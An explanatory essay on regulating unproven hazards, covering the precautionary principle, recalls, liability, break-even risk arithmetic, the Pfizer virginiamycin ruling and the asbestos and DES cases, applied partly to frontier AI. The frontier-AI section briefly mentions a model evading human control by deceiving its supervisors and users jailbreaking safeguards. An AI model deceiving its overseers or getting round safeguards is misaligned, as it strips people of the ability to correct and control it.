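# Regulating dangerous but unproven technologies: the precautionary principle, recalls and liability, and their use on frontier AI

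## What can a government do about a hazard that has not been proved?

Governments sometimes have to decide what to do about a technology before anyone can show how dangerous it is. The evidence may be a few odd test results, a theory of how harm could come about, or a warning from people who work on the technology. A government that waits for proof may get it only when people are injured. One that acts at once may ban or delay something useful and harmless. The law has three main tools: precautionary rules restrict a technology before there is proof of harm, recalls take a product off the market on suspicion, and liability makes someone pay after harm occurs. All three are older than artificial intelligence (AI), and governments now apply them, or argue about applying them, to the most capable AI systems.

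### Risk, uncertainty and two ways of being wrong

The usual terms come from the economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for measurable chances and "uncertainty" for unmeasurable ones. An insurer with a million drivers faces risk because its records show roughly how many will crash, though not which ones. A regulator assessing a new chemical or a new kind of software has no such record. Knight wanted to explain business profits, not regulation, but he considered the distinction fundamental and wrote in the opening chapter that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all".

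The distinction between risk and uncertainty is less clear in practice, because experts can give a probability for almost anything when asked. That number does not turn uncertainty into risk, because there is no series of past cases to check it against. An uncertain hazard is therefore a possible source of harm whose probability nobody can yet estimate with confidence.

A regulator facing an unproved hazard can make two errors. It can restrict something safe, which is a false alarm, or permit something dangerous, which is a missed hazard. Better evidence reduces both errors, but with the evidence fixed, the regulator can reduce one only by increasing the other. The more proof of danger it demands before acting, the fewer false alarms it will raise and the more hazards it will miss.

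When the evidence about a product's safety is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. If those who claim the product is dangerous must prove it, the product stays on sale, and the government risks missing a real hazard. If the maker must prove the product is safe, it stays off the market, and the government risks blocking a safe product. The precautionary principle says that a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify failing to act against a serious threat. Its stronger versions shift the burden of proof to the maker.

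### When each tool acts, and who must prove what

The tools fall at different points in a product's life, and the burden shifts from point to point.

| Tool | When it acts | Who must prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release approval | Before the public can use the product | The maker must satisfy an authority or licensed examiner that the product is safe enough | The product stays off the market |
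| Stop order, withdrawal or recall | Usually after release, before or after the first injuries | The authority must show grounds for suspecting danger; how strong they must be varies from law to law | The product usually stays in use |
| Liability | After harm | The injured person must show the harm and its cause, and often some fault or defect as well | The injured person bears the loss |

In European Union product law, a recall takes a product back from users, while a withdrawal only stops further supply. Americans often use "recall" for both, and for repairs too. A stop order is a binding government order to suspend or restrict something, and a government could issue one for an AI model during development or after release. The two basic forms of liability are negligence, under which the defendant pays only for failing to take reasonable care, and strict liability, under which the defendant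 pays even if it took reasonable care.

Liability seems the best tool for dealing with an unproved hazard, because no official has to estimate a probability in advance. The firm knows it will have to pay for any harm and can decide how careful to be. Whether this works depends on the activity. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), an economic analysis of accident law, lists four factors that should decide between safety rules and liability: whether the authority or the firm knows more about the danger, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For a new technology, these factors can conflict. The developer usually knows more than the regulator, which favours liability, but the harm may be more than the developer could pay for, which favours rules.

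*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models the second difficulty, using firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a firm has $50 billion in assets and insurance and a 0.4% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $4 billion, but the firm can expect to pay at most 0.4% of $50 billion, or $200 million. If a precaution would remove the danger for $1 billion, it would be worthwhile for society, but a firm that considered only its expected legal bill would not take it.

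Rules also have a weakness, because the regulators who write them lack perfect information. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, and that using both is generally better. So the practical argument tends to be about how much to rely on each.

### How likely must harm be before acting pays?

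A simple piece of arithmetic shows what a government needs to believe before it acts. Let p be the probability of harm if the government does nothing, L the size of the loss, e the share of that loss which the measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure, including any benefits the public gives up. Without the measure the expected loss is p × L. The measure removes a share e of it. Acting therefore pays if

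p × L × e > C

and the critical probability, above which acting pays, is C / (L × e).

Suppose a restriction would cost $2 billion and would prevent half of a feared $1 trillion loss. The critical probability, above which the restriction's expected benefit exceeds its cost, is 2 / (1,000 × 0.5) = 0.4%, or one in 250. If the $2 billion pays for one year of protection, the probability to compare with this threshold is the probability of harm in that year.

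This helps with an uncertain hazard because it replaces a hard question with an easier one. Nobody may be able to say what p is, but people who disagree about p may still agree that it is above 0.4%, or far below it. The trouble is that L and e are often guesses as well. With the cost still at $2 billion, the critical probability moves like this:

| Loss | Measure prevents 10% | Measure prevents 50% | Measure prevents 90% |
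|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 20% | 4% | 2.2% |
| $1 trillion | 2% | 0.4% | 0.22% |
| $10 trillion | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.022% |

The answer changes by a factor of 900 between the corners of that table. Someone who thinks the loss would be moderate and the measure would prevent only part of it needs strong evidence of danger, while someone who fears a catastrophe and trusts the measure needs almost none.

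When the size of the loss is uncertain, the threshold should be calculated from the expected loss. Suppose that the loss has a 90% chance of being $100 billion and a 10% chance of being $10 trillion, and that the measure prevents half of it either way. The expected loss is $1.09 trillion, which gives a threshold of 0.37%. Averaging the two separate thresholds, 4% and 0.04%, weighted by their probabilities, would wrongly give about 3.6%. The correct threshold is very close to the original answer, although the loss is most likely to be a tenth of the original figure, because the unlikely $10 trillion loss accounts for nearly all of the expected loss.

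It does so only if the measure would still work in a catastrophe. If the measure prevents half of a $100 billion loss but only 5% of a $10 trillion one, the threshold rises to about 2.1%. So a government that uses the worst case to justify a rule ought to ask how well the rule would work in that case rather than on average.

US officials have applied this kind of reasoning to a real rule, a proposal to require more documents from travellers at American land borders. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) took an insurance industry model's estimate of the expected loss from terrorism, $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, and solved for e. The rule would have to cut terrorism risk by 7% to 13% to cover its cost. If the expected loss were half as large, the required cut would double, to between 14% and 26%.

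The exercise has limits. The attack probabilities came from panels of experts. The model also left out several kinds of loss, including government property and indirect economic damage, so the required cut in risk was probably too high. LaTourrette and Willis stress that a break-even figure shows what a rule has to achieve but not whether it will. They also point out that terrorists may respond to a defence by choosing another target, which would move the risk and make e smaller than it looks.

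### What waiting is worth

The formula assumes the choice is final, but a government can impose a temporary measure and use the time to learn more. This lets it put off an irreversible step until better information arrives, and economists call the gain from waiting quasi-option value.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Clearing is permanent. Keeping the forest for ever is worth 320 if it turns out to be ecologically precious and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140 in either case. A government that waits to find out will therefore get 320 or 140, while one that commits itself to preservation for ever will get 320 or 60. At even odds (a simplification of the OECD's example), waiting is worth 230 on average and committing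 is worth 190. The difference of 40 comes entirely from choosing after the facts are known.

The same effect can make the 0.4% threshold wrong. Suppose a new product has a 10% chance of being a dangerous type, in which case it has a 2% chance of causing the $1 trillion loss, and is otherwise harmless. The overall probability of harm is 0.2%, half the threshold. A permanent restriction would cost $2 billion and save $1 billion on average, so under the formula the government should leave the product alone.

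Now suppose the government can delay the product for a few months, at a cost of $200 million, while testers find out which type it is. If it is the dangerous type, the restriction saves $10 billion at a cost of $2 billion, a net gain of $8 billion. A one-in-ten chance of that gain is worth $800 million, four times the cost of the delay. The tests do not have to be very good. As long as they never wrongly identify a harmless product as dangerous, the delay is worth its cost if they detect more than a quarter of the dangerous ones.

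The case for delay depends on release being hard to undo. If the government could allow the product's release, monitor it, and withdraw it with little damage, it would learn the same thing without the delay. The OECD adds that delay gains nothing if further study cannot resolve the ignorance, and that the damage may grow in the meantime, as it does when governments put off action on global warming. The effect of uncertainty is also not always large. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, uncertainty justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

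Some information about a technology comes only from using it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by scaling a technology up, which risks an irreversible mistake, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. They favour a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately knows. Roughly, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose based on its own information. The firm is more willing to take the risk than society is, so if it scales up less than the cap allows, it has probably seen something worrying, and society gains from its caution.

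The proof assumes that scaling up is irreversible and that the regulator can enforce the cap. It does not show where the cap should go or that a government should already have imposed one. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves wrote in June 2026 that a 2023 open letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments "seems premature" in hindsight, because up to then more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal.

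Delay can also be valuable because people use the time to make the technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents an economic model of AI development in which safety knowledge lowers the danger. Building that knowledge takes the same computing power that advances capabilities, and nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In such a model, the value of a month's pause depends on how much safety work people do during it.

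### What makes frontier AI a hard case

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify such models by the computing power used to train them. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) included danger in the definition, describing frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because they wanted precautions to start before anyone had confirmed the danger. They suggested using a very large amount of training computation as an initial way to identify these models, and cited an estimate that 10^26 arithmetic operations would be more than had been used to train any model by then. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute and that better data or algorithms can produce a leading model with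 less computation.

There are two broad kinds of harm at issue. People might misuse a model to carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, or a model might evade human control, for instance by deceiving the people who supervise it.

People usually associate approval and recall with drugs and cars, but a frontier model differs from both in ways that matter for every tool on the time line. A drug company seeks approval for particular conditions, and a car maker knows that people will drive the car. A frontier model has no set list of uses and may write advertising copy, legal advice and computer code. Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test for everything such a model might be able to do. An examiner can find a dangerous ability much more easily than rule one out.

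The product also changes after release. Developers update it, customers train it further on their own data, and other companies connect it to search engines and other software. Users find new ways to get better results from it. They discovered early on, for example, that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers. Some users look for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. An approval therefore covers the model as it was when tested, with the techniques the testers knew.

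Many frontier models run on servers that the developer controls or rents, and customers reach them over the internet. Recalling such a model can be far easier than recalling cars, because the developer can cut off access for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, anyone can keep and run a copy. A later recall order would stop further official downloads but do little about existing copies, so e in the formula would be small. Releasing an open-weight model is therefore close to irreversible, which strengthens the case for waiting.

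Keeping a model on the developer's own servers only partly solves the problem. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week other people had posted them on several websites. Rivals can also build their own version. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that DeepMind had a language model better than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. Thieves can also take a model before its release, while a regulator is still reviewing the application for approval.

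## What does the precautionary principle require?

Lawmakers and campaigners have worded the precautionary principle in many ways, and they disagree about how serious a threat must be before it applies and who has to produce the evidence.

### From German forests to the Rio Declaration

The precautionary principle grew out of West German environmental law in the 1970s. Forests were dying, and lawmakers restricted substances they suspected of causing the damage, although the evidence was inconclusive. They called the idea *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word for foresight or providing in advance. The usual English translation is "precautionary principle".

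Governments soon applied the idea to the North Sea. In 1987 ministers agreed that they might have to limit the most dangerous pollutants "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". In 1990 they promised to act even where no scientific evidence proved a link between emissions and effects, though only for substances that were persistent, toxic and likely to build up in living things. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a set of guidelines from the EU's executive body, quotes both declarations. Under the 1990 promise, governments would still rely on what chemists already know about a type of substance to make up for missing proof about a particular one.

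The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government that does nothing breaks this rule only if scientific doubt was its reason, so it can still decline to act because a measure would cost too much.

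A stricter version came from a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. The 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists there agreed that any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment" calls for precautionary measures, even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. They also put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. They left out Rio's requirements that the damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective.

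The Wingspread group had no power to make law. The EU treaty did give the precautionary principle legal force, but mentioned it only in connection with the environment and did not define it. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000 set two conditions for using it. Someone must have identified a possible harmful effect, and scientists must have evaluated the available data and been unable to determine the risk with enough certainty. Under the guidelines, decision-makers should take account of a warning even if only a minority of scientists support it, provided those scientists are credible and reputable.

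The response can range from a public warning or a research grant to a ban, and the Commission accepts that doing nothing may be right. Any measure must be proportionate to the level of protection the government has chosen and consistent with what it has done in similar cases. It must not discriminate, for example by treating imports more harshly without good reason. Officials must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops.

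| Wording | What triggers action | What follows | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | A threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Governments may not cite uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures | Not stated; usually those who want action |
| Wingspread statement | A threat of any harm to health or the environment | Precautionary measures | The proponent of the activity |
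| European Commission | A possible harm that scientists have evaluated but cannot measure with enough certainty | Anything from no action to a ban, subject to proportionality and review | The maker, for products that need approval; otherwise decided case by case |

The Rio Declaration is the standard example of a weak version of the principle, and the Wingspread Statement of a strong one. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the strong version also covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible, and it reverses the burden of proof.

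The Commission's position on the burden of proof lies between the two. EU law already treats drugs, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until their makers show otherwise. For most other products, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. The Commission would let a particular measure shift the burden to the producer, but it refuses to make this a general rule. One purpose of the shift is to let the firms that profit from a product pay for the missing research.

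The guidelines also distinguish precaution from the caution that scientists build into their estimates. A toxicologist setting an acceptable daily intake applies a safety factor, and uses a larger one when the data are poor. Precaution, in the Commission's sense, is a political decision for cases where the data are too poor for that calculation. A government that confuses the two may adjust for the same uncertainty twice.

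### How a court turned the principle into a test

In the 1990s, European farmers added low doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster on less food. One of these drugs was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer Animal Health produced. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class of antibiotics that includes some doctors use against human infections. The worry was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the whole class and that the resistance would spread to people.

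Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin from animal feed after a warning from its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins (Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). In July 1998 the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and said that a full risk assessment would need figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. A week later Denmark submitted a study on live rats as fresh evidence that resistance could spread to people, but the committee replied that the study contained nothing new. That December the Council, which represents member states' governments, still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed.

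Pfizer asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban, and lost in September 2002. Segnana's commentary and the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), show how the judges turned the principle into a legal test.

Before acting, an authority must obtain as thorough a scientific risk assessment as the urgency allows, from experts who are independent and open about their reasoning. The assessment does not have to prove the danger, but the data available at the time must adequately support the suspicion. A hypothetical risk is not enough, and the court refused to accept "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". For virginiamycin, the court pointed to three scientific studies that the EU institutions had relied on. The authority also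 may not aim for zero risk, because nobody can prove that feeding antibiotics to animals carries no risk.

The authority then decides how much risk society should accept, which the court regarded as a political choice. The Council could therefore depart from its committee's advice, but only if it gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the committee's. The committee's brief dismissal of the rat study did not count as scientific advice because the committee had given no reasons. The Council would normally have had to obtain a proper opinion, but the court made an exception because the institutions already had enough information to take the study into account.

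The ban also had to be proportionate. Pfizer said that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could deal with any resistance, and that the resistant bacteria infected only patients with defective immune systems. The judges answered that resistance was appearing worldwide and was virtually irreversible, that doctors needed several antibiotics to choose from, and that a government could legitimately protect its most vulnerable patients. They held that the ban was not disproportionate to the aim of protecting health.

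The Council had called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation. An interim measure can still last a long time. Under the Commission's guidelines, a precautionary measure stays in place as long as the data remain inconclusive and society considers the risk too high. World Trade Organization rules on food safety and on animal and plant health are similar. A country may act on insufficient evidence if it uses the information it has, but it can keep the measure only if it looks for the missing evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

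The Pfizer test is much stricter about procedure than about the final decision. The judges looked for a manifest error and declined to choose between the rival scientific views. In a parallel case brought by Alpharma, which made another of the banned antibiotics, they upheld the ban although the committee had given no opinion on that drug. They held that the institutions already knew enough about other drugs of the same class. Segnana defends this restraint, arguing that political bodies, rather than scientists, should decide whether society accepts an uncertain risk. That seems right, but it means that a court will catch a government that skips the scientific assessment much more reliably than one that weighs the evidence badly.

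Challengers can also use the principle against an authority that has been too lenient. In 2007 the same court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat after Sweden challenged it. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats the principle as an inner limit on the EU institutions' discretion.

A recent fishing dispute suggests that proportionality has some force, though perhaps not much. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025) concerns the EU's challenge to a British ban on catching sandeels. The ban took effect in March 2024 and covered English waters of the North Sea and all Scottish waters. The arbitrators upheld the Scottish closure, but LexisNexis' *EU–UK TCA arbitration upholds North Sea sandeel ban* (2025) reports that they found a procedural breach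 of proportionality in the English one. According to the UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report*, the ruling does not oblige the government to reopen English waters.

### Does the strong version forbid everything?

If any threat of harm is enough to trigger the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, every option a regulator has for a new heart drug triggers it. Releasing the drug may harm patients through side effects nobody has found, and withholding it may lead to the deaths of patients it would have saved. A limited release carries some of both risks.

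The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), where he rejects the strong version because "it leads in no direction at all". He puts it more bluntly in *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, where he writes that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates". Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why people who rely on the strong version still feel that it gives them an answer. People notice vivid dangers, dislike losses more than they value gains, and tend to trust whatever seems natural, so they see the risks of a new product and overlook those of restricting it.

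A defender could avoid the contradiction by replying that the Wingspread rule applies only to activities, and that keeping a drug off the market is not an activity. But that makes the rule arbitrary, because it would then count the death of a patient killed by a drug and ignore the death of one who died because the drug was unavailable, with no reason for the difference.

By contrast, hardly anyone disagrees with the weak version, which Sunstein has called a truism. People buy smoke detectors without being certain of a fire, and governments routinely regulate without full certainty. But a government cannot use the weak version to decide when to act or how much to spend.

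It is a truism that uncertainty alone is no reason for inaction, but people often deny it when it suits them. Pfizer complained in part that the studies did not give a definitive answer, and the court replied that the Council did not have to wait for more research. If authorities always had to wait for the harm, the judges said, the principle would have no purpose. The truism is useful enough to help decide a lawsuit, but it gives a government too little guidance to choose between a ban, a warning and no action.

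### Four attempts at a better rule

Several writers have tried to formulate versions of the principle that give more guidance than the weak version without forbidding everything. The ban on virginiamycin is a good test of these proposals because the evidence was incomplete and both sides had serious arguments.

#### Gardiner: maximin under limited conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurd as a general rule. If one investment pays $10 whatever happens and another pays either $9 or $1 million, maximin requires choosing the first. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet certain conditions. He takes three from the political philosopher John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about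 gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

The investment example fails because anyone would care about the chance of a million dollars. Virginiamycin is a stronger case. The scientific committee had said that a full risk assessment was impossible without better data, and a ban meant giving up faster livestock growth and cheaper feed, which most people would probably accept to keep a medicine. The route to harm was also realistic, because researchers had evidence that resistance could spread. It is less clear that the worst outcome was unacceptable. Losing a drug that some very ill patients need is grave, but Pfizer maintained that doctors would have other drugs. A government also has to check that the ban itself has no unacceptable outcome.

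The requirement of realism stops a critic from rejecting a precaution just by imagining a way it could lead to disaster. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that others have proposed similar limits under different names, such as an "anti-paranoia requirement". Calling an outcome realistic sounds like giving it a probability, which the first condition assumes nobody can do. This tension is manageable if one can know that a mechanism works without knowing how often it does. For example, biologists knew that bacteria could pass on resistance long before anyone could say how many patients would be harmed by feeding virginiamycin to pigs.

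Gardiner's critics question whether precaution has a single core. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several precautionary practices from navigation better match people's intuitions, and that nobody can rank these practices by strength.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) suggests basing precaution on risk-avoidance, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, rather than on ambiguity-aversion, which is a dislike of unknown odds. Suppose a policy has an even chance of producing a benefit of 100 or nothing, while a safe alternative produces 40. The gamble is better on average, by 50 to 40, but someone who gives the bad outcome three-quarters of the weight values the gamble at only 25 and chooses the safe alternative. Maximin is the extreme case, with all the weight on the worst outcome. Once scientists have measured the odds, ambiguity-aversion no longer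 provides a reason for caution, but risk-avoidance still does.

#### Steel: a precaution must pass its own test

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel answers the charge of paralysis more directly. He argues that precautions should be proportional to the threat, which he breaks into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a measure must not also count against it. Efficiency means that a government should choose the least costly of the measures that pass the consistency test.

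To apply this, a government has to say how much harm and how much evidence trigger action, and then apply the same standard to its own remedy. Suppose the threshold is credible experimental evidence that a practice could destroy the usefulness of a human medicine. Using virginiamycin in feed meets that threshold. Banning it would also meet the threshold if equally good evidence showed that animals would fall ill more often without the drug and that farmers would then treat them with larger amounts of other important antibiotics, so the rule could not support the ban. If those effects are only a guess, the rule still supports the ban.

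Efficiency favours a narrow measure. The Council banned four feed antibiotics that doctors also used and left four others available, which cost less than banning all eight. The Council would still have to ask whether a milder restriction on virginiamycin would have protected patients equally well.

This deals with Sunstein's objection, because two options can both carry risks without both reaching the trigger. But it leaves open where the trigger should be. Officials who have already decided what they want could set it so that the product reaches it and their remedy does not. They would at least have to state the trigger publicly and apply it again in the next case.

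#### Sunstein: catastrophes only

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposes replacing the precautionary principle with an anti-catastrophe principle for potentially catastrophic dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. Under this principle, governments should pay special attention to the worst outcomes and try to eliminate them, but should also consider what this costs and prefer the cheapest effective means. For other risks, he relies mainly on cost-benefit analysis.

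Whether virginiamycin qualifies under Sunstein's principle depends on how the hazard is described. Losing one class of antibiotics would be a serious medical problem but probably not a catastrophe in Sunstein's sense, so the ban would have to pass an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, such as the break-even calculation. But a regulator could also see the drug as contributing to a general failure of antibiotics, which would be catastrophic. Since the biology is the same under both descriptions, the principle needs a further rule for choosing between them, and it is hard to see what that rule would be.

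#### Taleb and colleagues: avoiding ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, and four co-authors make a mathematical argument about ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. They think averages are misleading when ruin is possible.

To see why, suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything she has on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling her money and a 40% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises her expected wealth by 20%, so after ten bets it is about 6.2 times what she started with. By then, though, she has a 99.4% chance of having nothing. Her expected wealth is high only because of the small chance that she wins all ten bets.

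More generally, if each exposure carries an independent probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is

(1 − p)^n

If each exposure carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is 63% after 1,000 exposures and more than 99% after 5,000. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that society should refuse any activity that carries even a small risk of global ruin unless its proponents can show that it is safe. They accept ordinary risk management where harm would stay local. They apply the strict rule to genetically modified crops, which can spread, but not to small-scale nuclear power, because they expect the damage from an accident to remain limited.

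The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that p stays the same. If the first exposure carries a 1% risk and people learn enough to halve the risk each time, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 2%, however many exposures follow. The argument also depends on the alternative being safe. If giving up modified crops left farmers unable to stop a plant disease that could cause a global famine, both choices would carry a risk of ruin, and Sunstein's objection would apply again.

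Resistance to virginiamycin has some of the features that concern Taleb and his co-authors. It can cross borders, the court considered it virtually irreversible, and farmers repeatedly exposed the world to it by using the drug. But medicine and society would carry on with other antibiotics if this group were lost. That loss would not be ruin in their sense, so the ruin argument does not by itself justify the ban.

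### The version that survives

The most defensible version of the principle is close to the Pfizer test, with Steel's consistency requirement added. If scientists have assessed the evidence and found a realistic way for a product to cause serious or irreversible harm, a government may restrict it before there is proof. The restriction must pass the same test as the product, impose no more burden than the protection requires, and remain open to review. Maximin and the ruin argument can justify stronger measures in the few cases that meet their conditions.

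This version permits action more clearly than it requires it. A duty to act arises only when a legislature has also decided how much risk the public should bear, as the EU has done by committing its institutions to a high level of health protection. Even then, no formulation of the principle sets a numerical threshold for how much evidence makes a harm realistic. The scientific committee and the Council had largely the same material on virginiamycin but disagreed about whether it was enough for a ban.

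Review is also difficult because someone has to do the research. The European Commission insists that tight budgets and political priorities should not excuse long delays. But a company may stop paying for studies once it has lost its market, and a government content with its ban has little reason to look for evidence against it. A measure adopted on inconclusive evidence can then stay in force because nobody has gathered more.

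## How often has acting before proof been right?

Writers on precaution have collected many cases of hazards that governments missed, and far fewer of safe products that governments wrongly restricted. It is unclear how much of that difference is real, because one kind of mistake is easier to find than the other.

### Two missed hazards

The best-known collection of missed hazards is a two-volume work by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. The first volume was published in 2001 and the second, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2013. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the first volume's editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities did about it.

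In 1898, Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were plainly dangerous to health. A government medical inspector looked at the dust under a microscope and saw sharp, glass-like particles. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the 2001 volume, that officials ignored Deane's report and two similar ones that followed, although nobody had refuted them.

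In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked with asbestos for 14 years and said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray added that factories were reportedly now taking more care to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked the story of the nine deaths. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

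A proper study came in 1930, when government inspectors examined 363 asbestos workers and found asbestosis, a lung disease, in a quarter of them and in 66% of those who had worked for 20 years or more. These figures were probably too low, because the sample excluded workers who had left through ill health. Britain introduced dust regulations the next year, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years. Meanwhile, researchers found that asbestos also caused lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer that can follow a few months' exposure and takes about 40 years to appear.

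Europe's full ban on the import and use of asbestos came in 2005, 107 years after Deane's warning, according to Europeana's *Catastrophic collateral damage*. Gee and Greenberg give a possible toll of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the EU over the 35 years after their chapter appeared. That figure excludes everyone who had already died and includes some people whom no realistic ban would have saved. A Dutch estimate quoted in their chapter comes closer to measuring the losses caused by delay. By that estimate, a ban in the Netherlands in 1965, rather than 1993, would have spared some 34,000 victims and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs.

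Asbestos is a weaker argument for precaution than it first appears. By 1930 the British government had good evidence of asbestosis, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. A Dutch ban in 1965 would have needed hardly any precaution because the danger was already known. Precaution would have made the difference from roughly 1898 to 1930, when the obvious measure was better ventilation rather than a ban.

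The drug DES (diethylstilbestrol), a synthetic oestrogen, is a clearer case. Doctors gave it to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, although by 1938 it had produced tumours in mice. In 1953 a Chicago trial of about 1,600 women found that it did not prevent miscarriages, but doctors went on prescribing it. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston reported on eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer. The mothers of seven of them had taken DES while pregnant. That November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told doctors to stop giving it to pregnant women.

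American health authorities estimate that 5 to 10 million people in the US, including both mothers and their children, were exposed to diethylstilbestrol. About one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed the cancer. Infertility was a much more common result. Hoover and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, found that it affected 33% of exposed daughters by age 45, compared with 16% of unexposed women.

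Nobody in 1953 could have predicted this, but once the trial had shown that the drug did not work, even a remote chance of harm was enough reason to stop using it. Patients would have lost almost nothing, so C in the break-even formula was close to zero. At the time, however, American law required drug makers to show only that a drug was safe, not that it worked.

Asbestos and DES show that governments can ignore correct warnings for decades. But both cases come from *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), whose editors chose cases that had ended in harm, so they can't tell us how often warnings are correct. Finding that out would require listing all the warnings scientists gave in a certain period, including the forgotten ones, and checking how each turned out.

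### The search for false alarms

The editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. The second volume tried to fill this gap. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts. Most of the cases came from a handful of books and articles, several by critics of environmental regulation.

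To count as a false alarm under their definition, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted to reduce the suspected risk, and later evidence must show with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Their table of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
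| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had to carry a warning label in the US from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally think the mechanism responsible does not operate in people. The other three false alarms were food irradiation, a maize disease and swine flu. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animal studies suggested harm, and approved no further uses of food irradiation until the 1980s. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a blight returned as severely as in 1970, but it did not.

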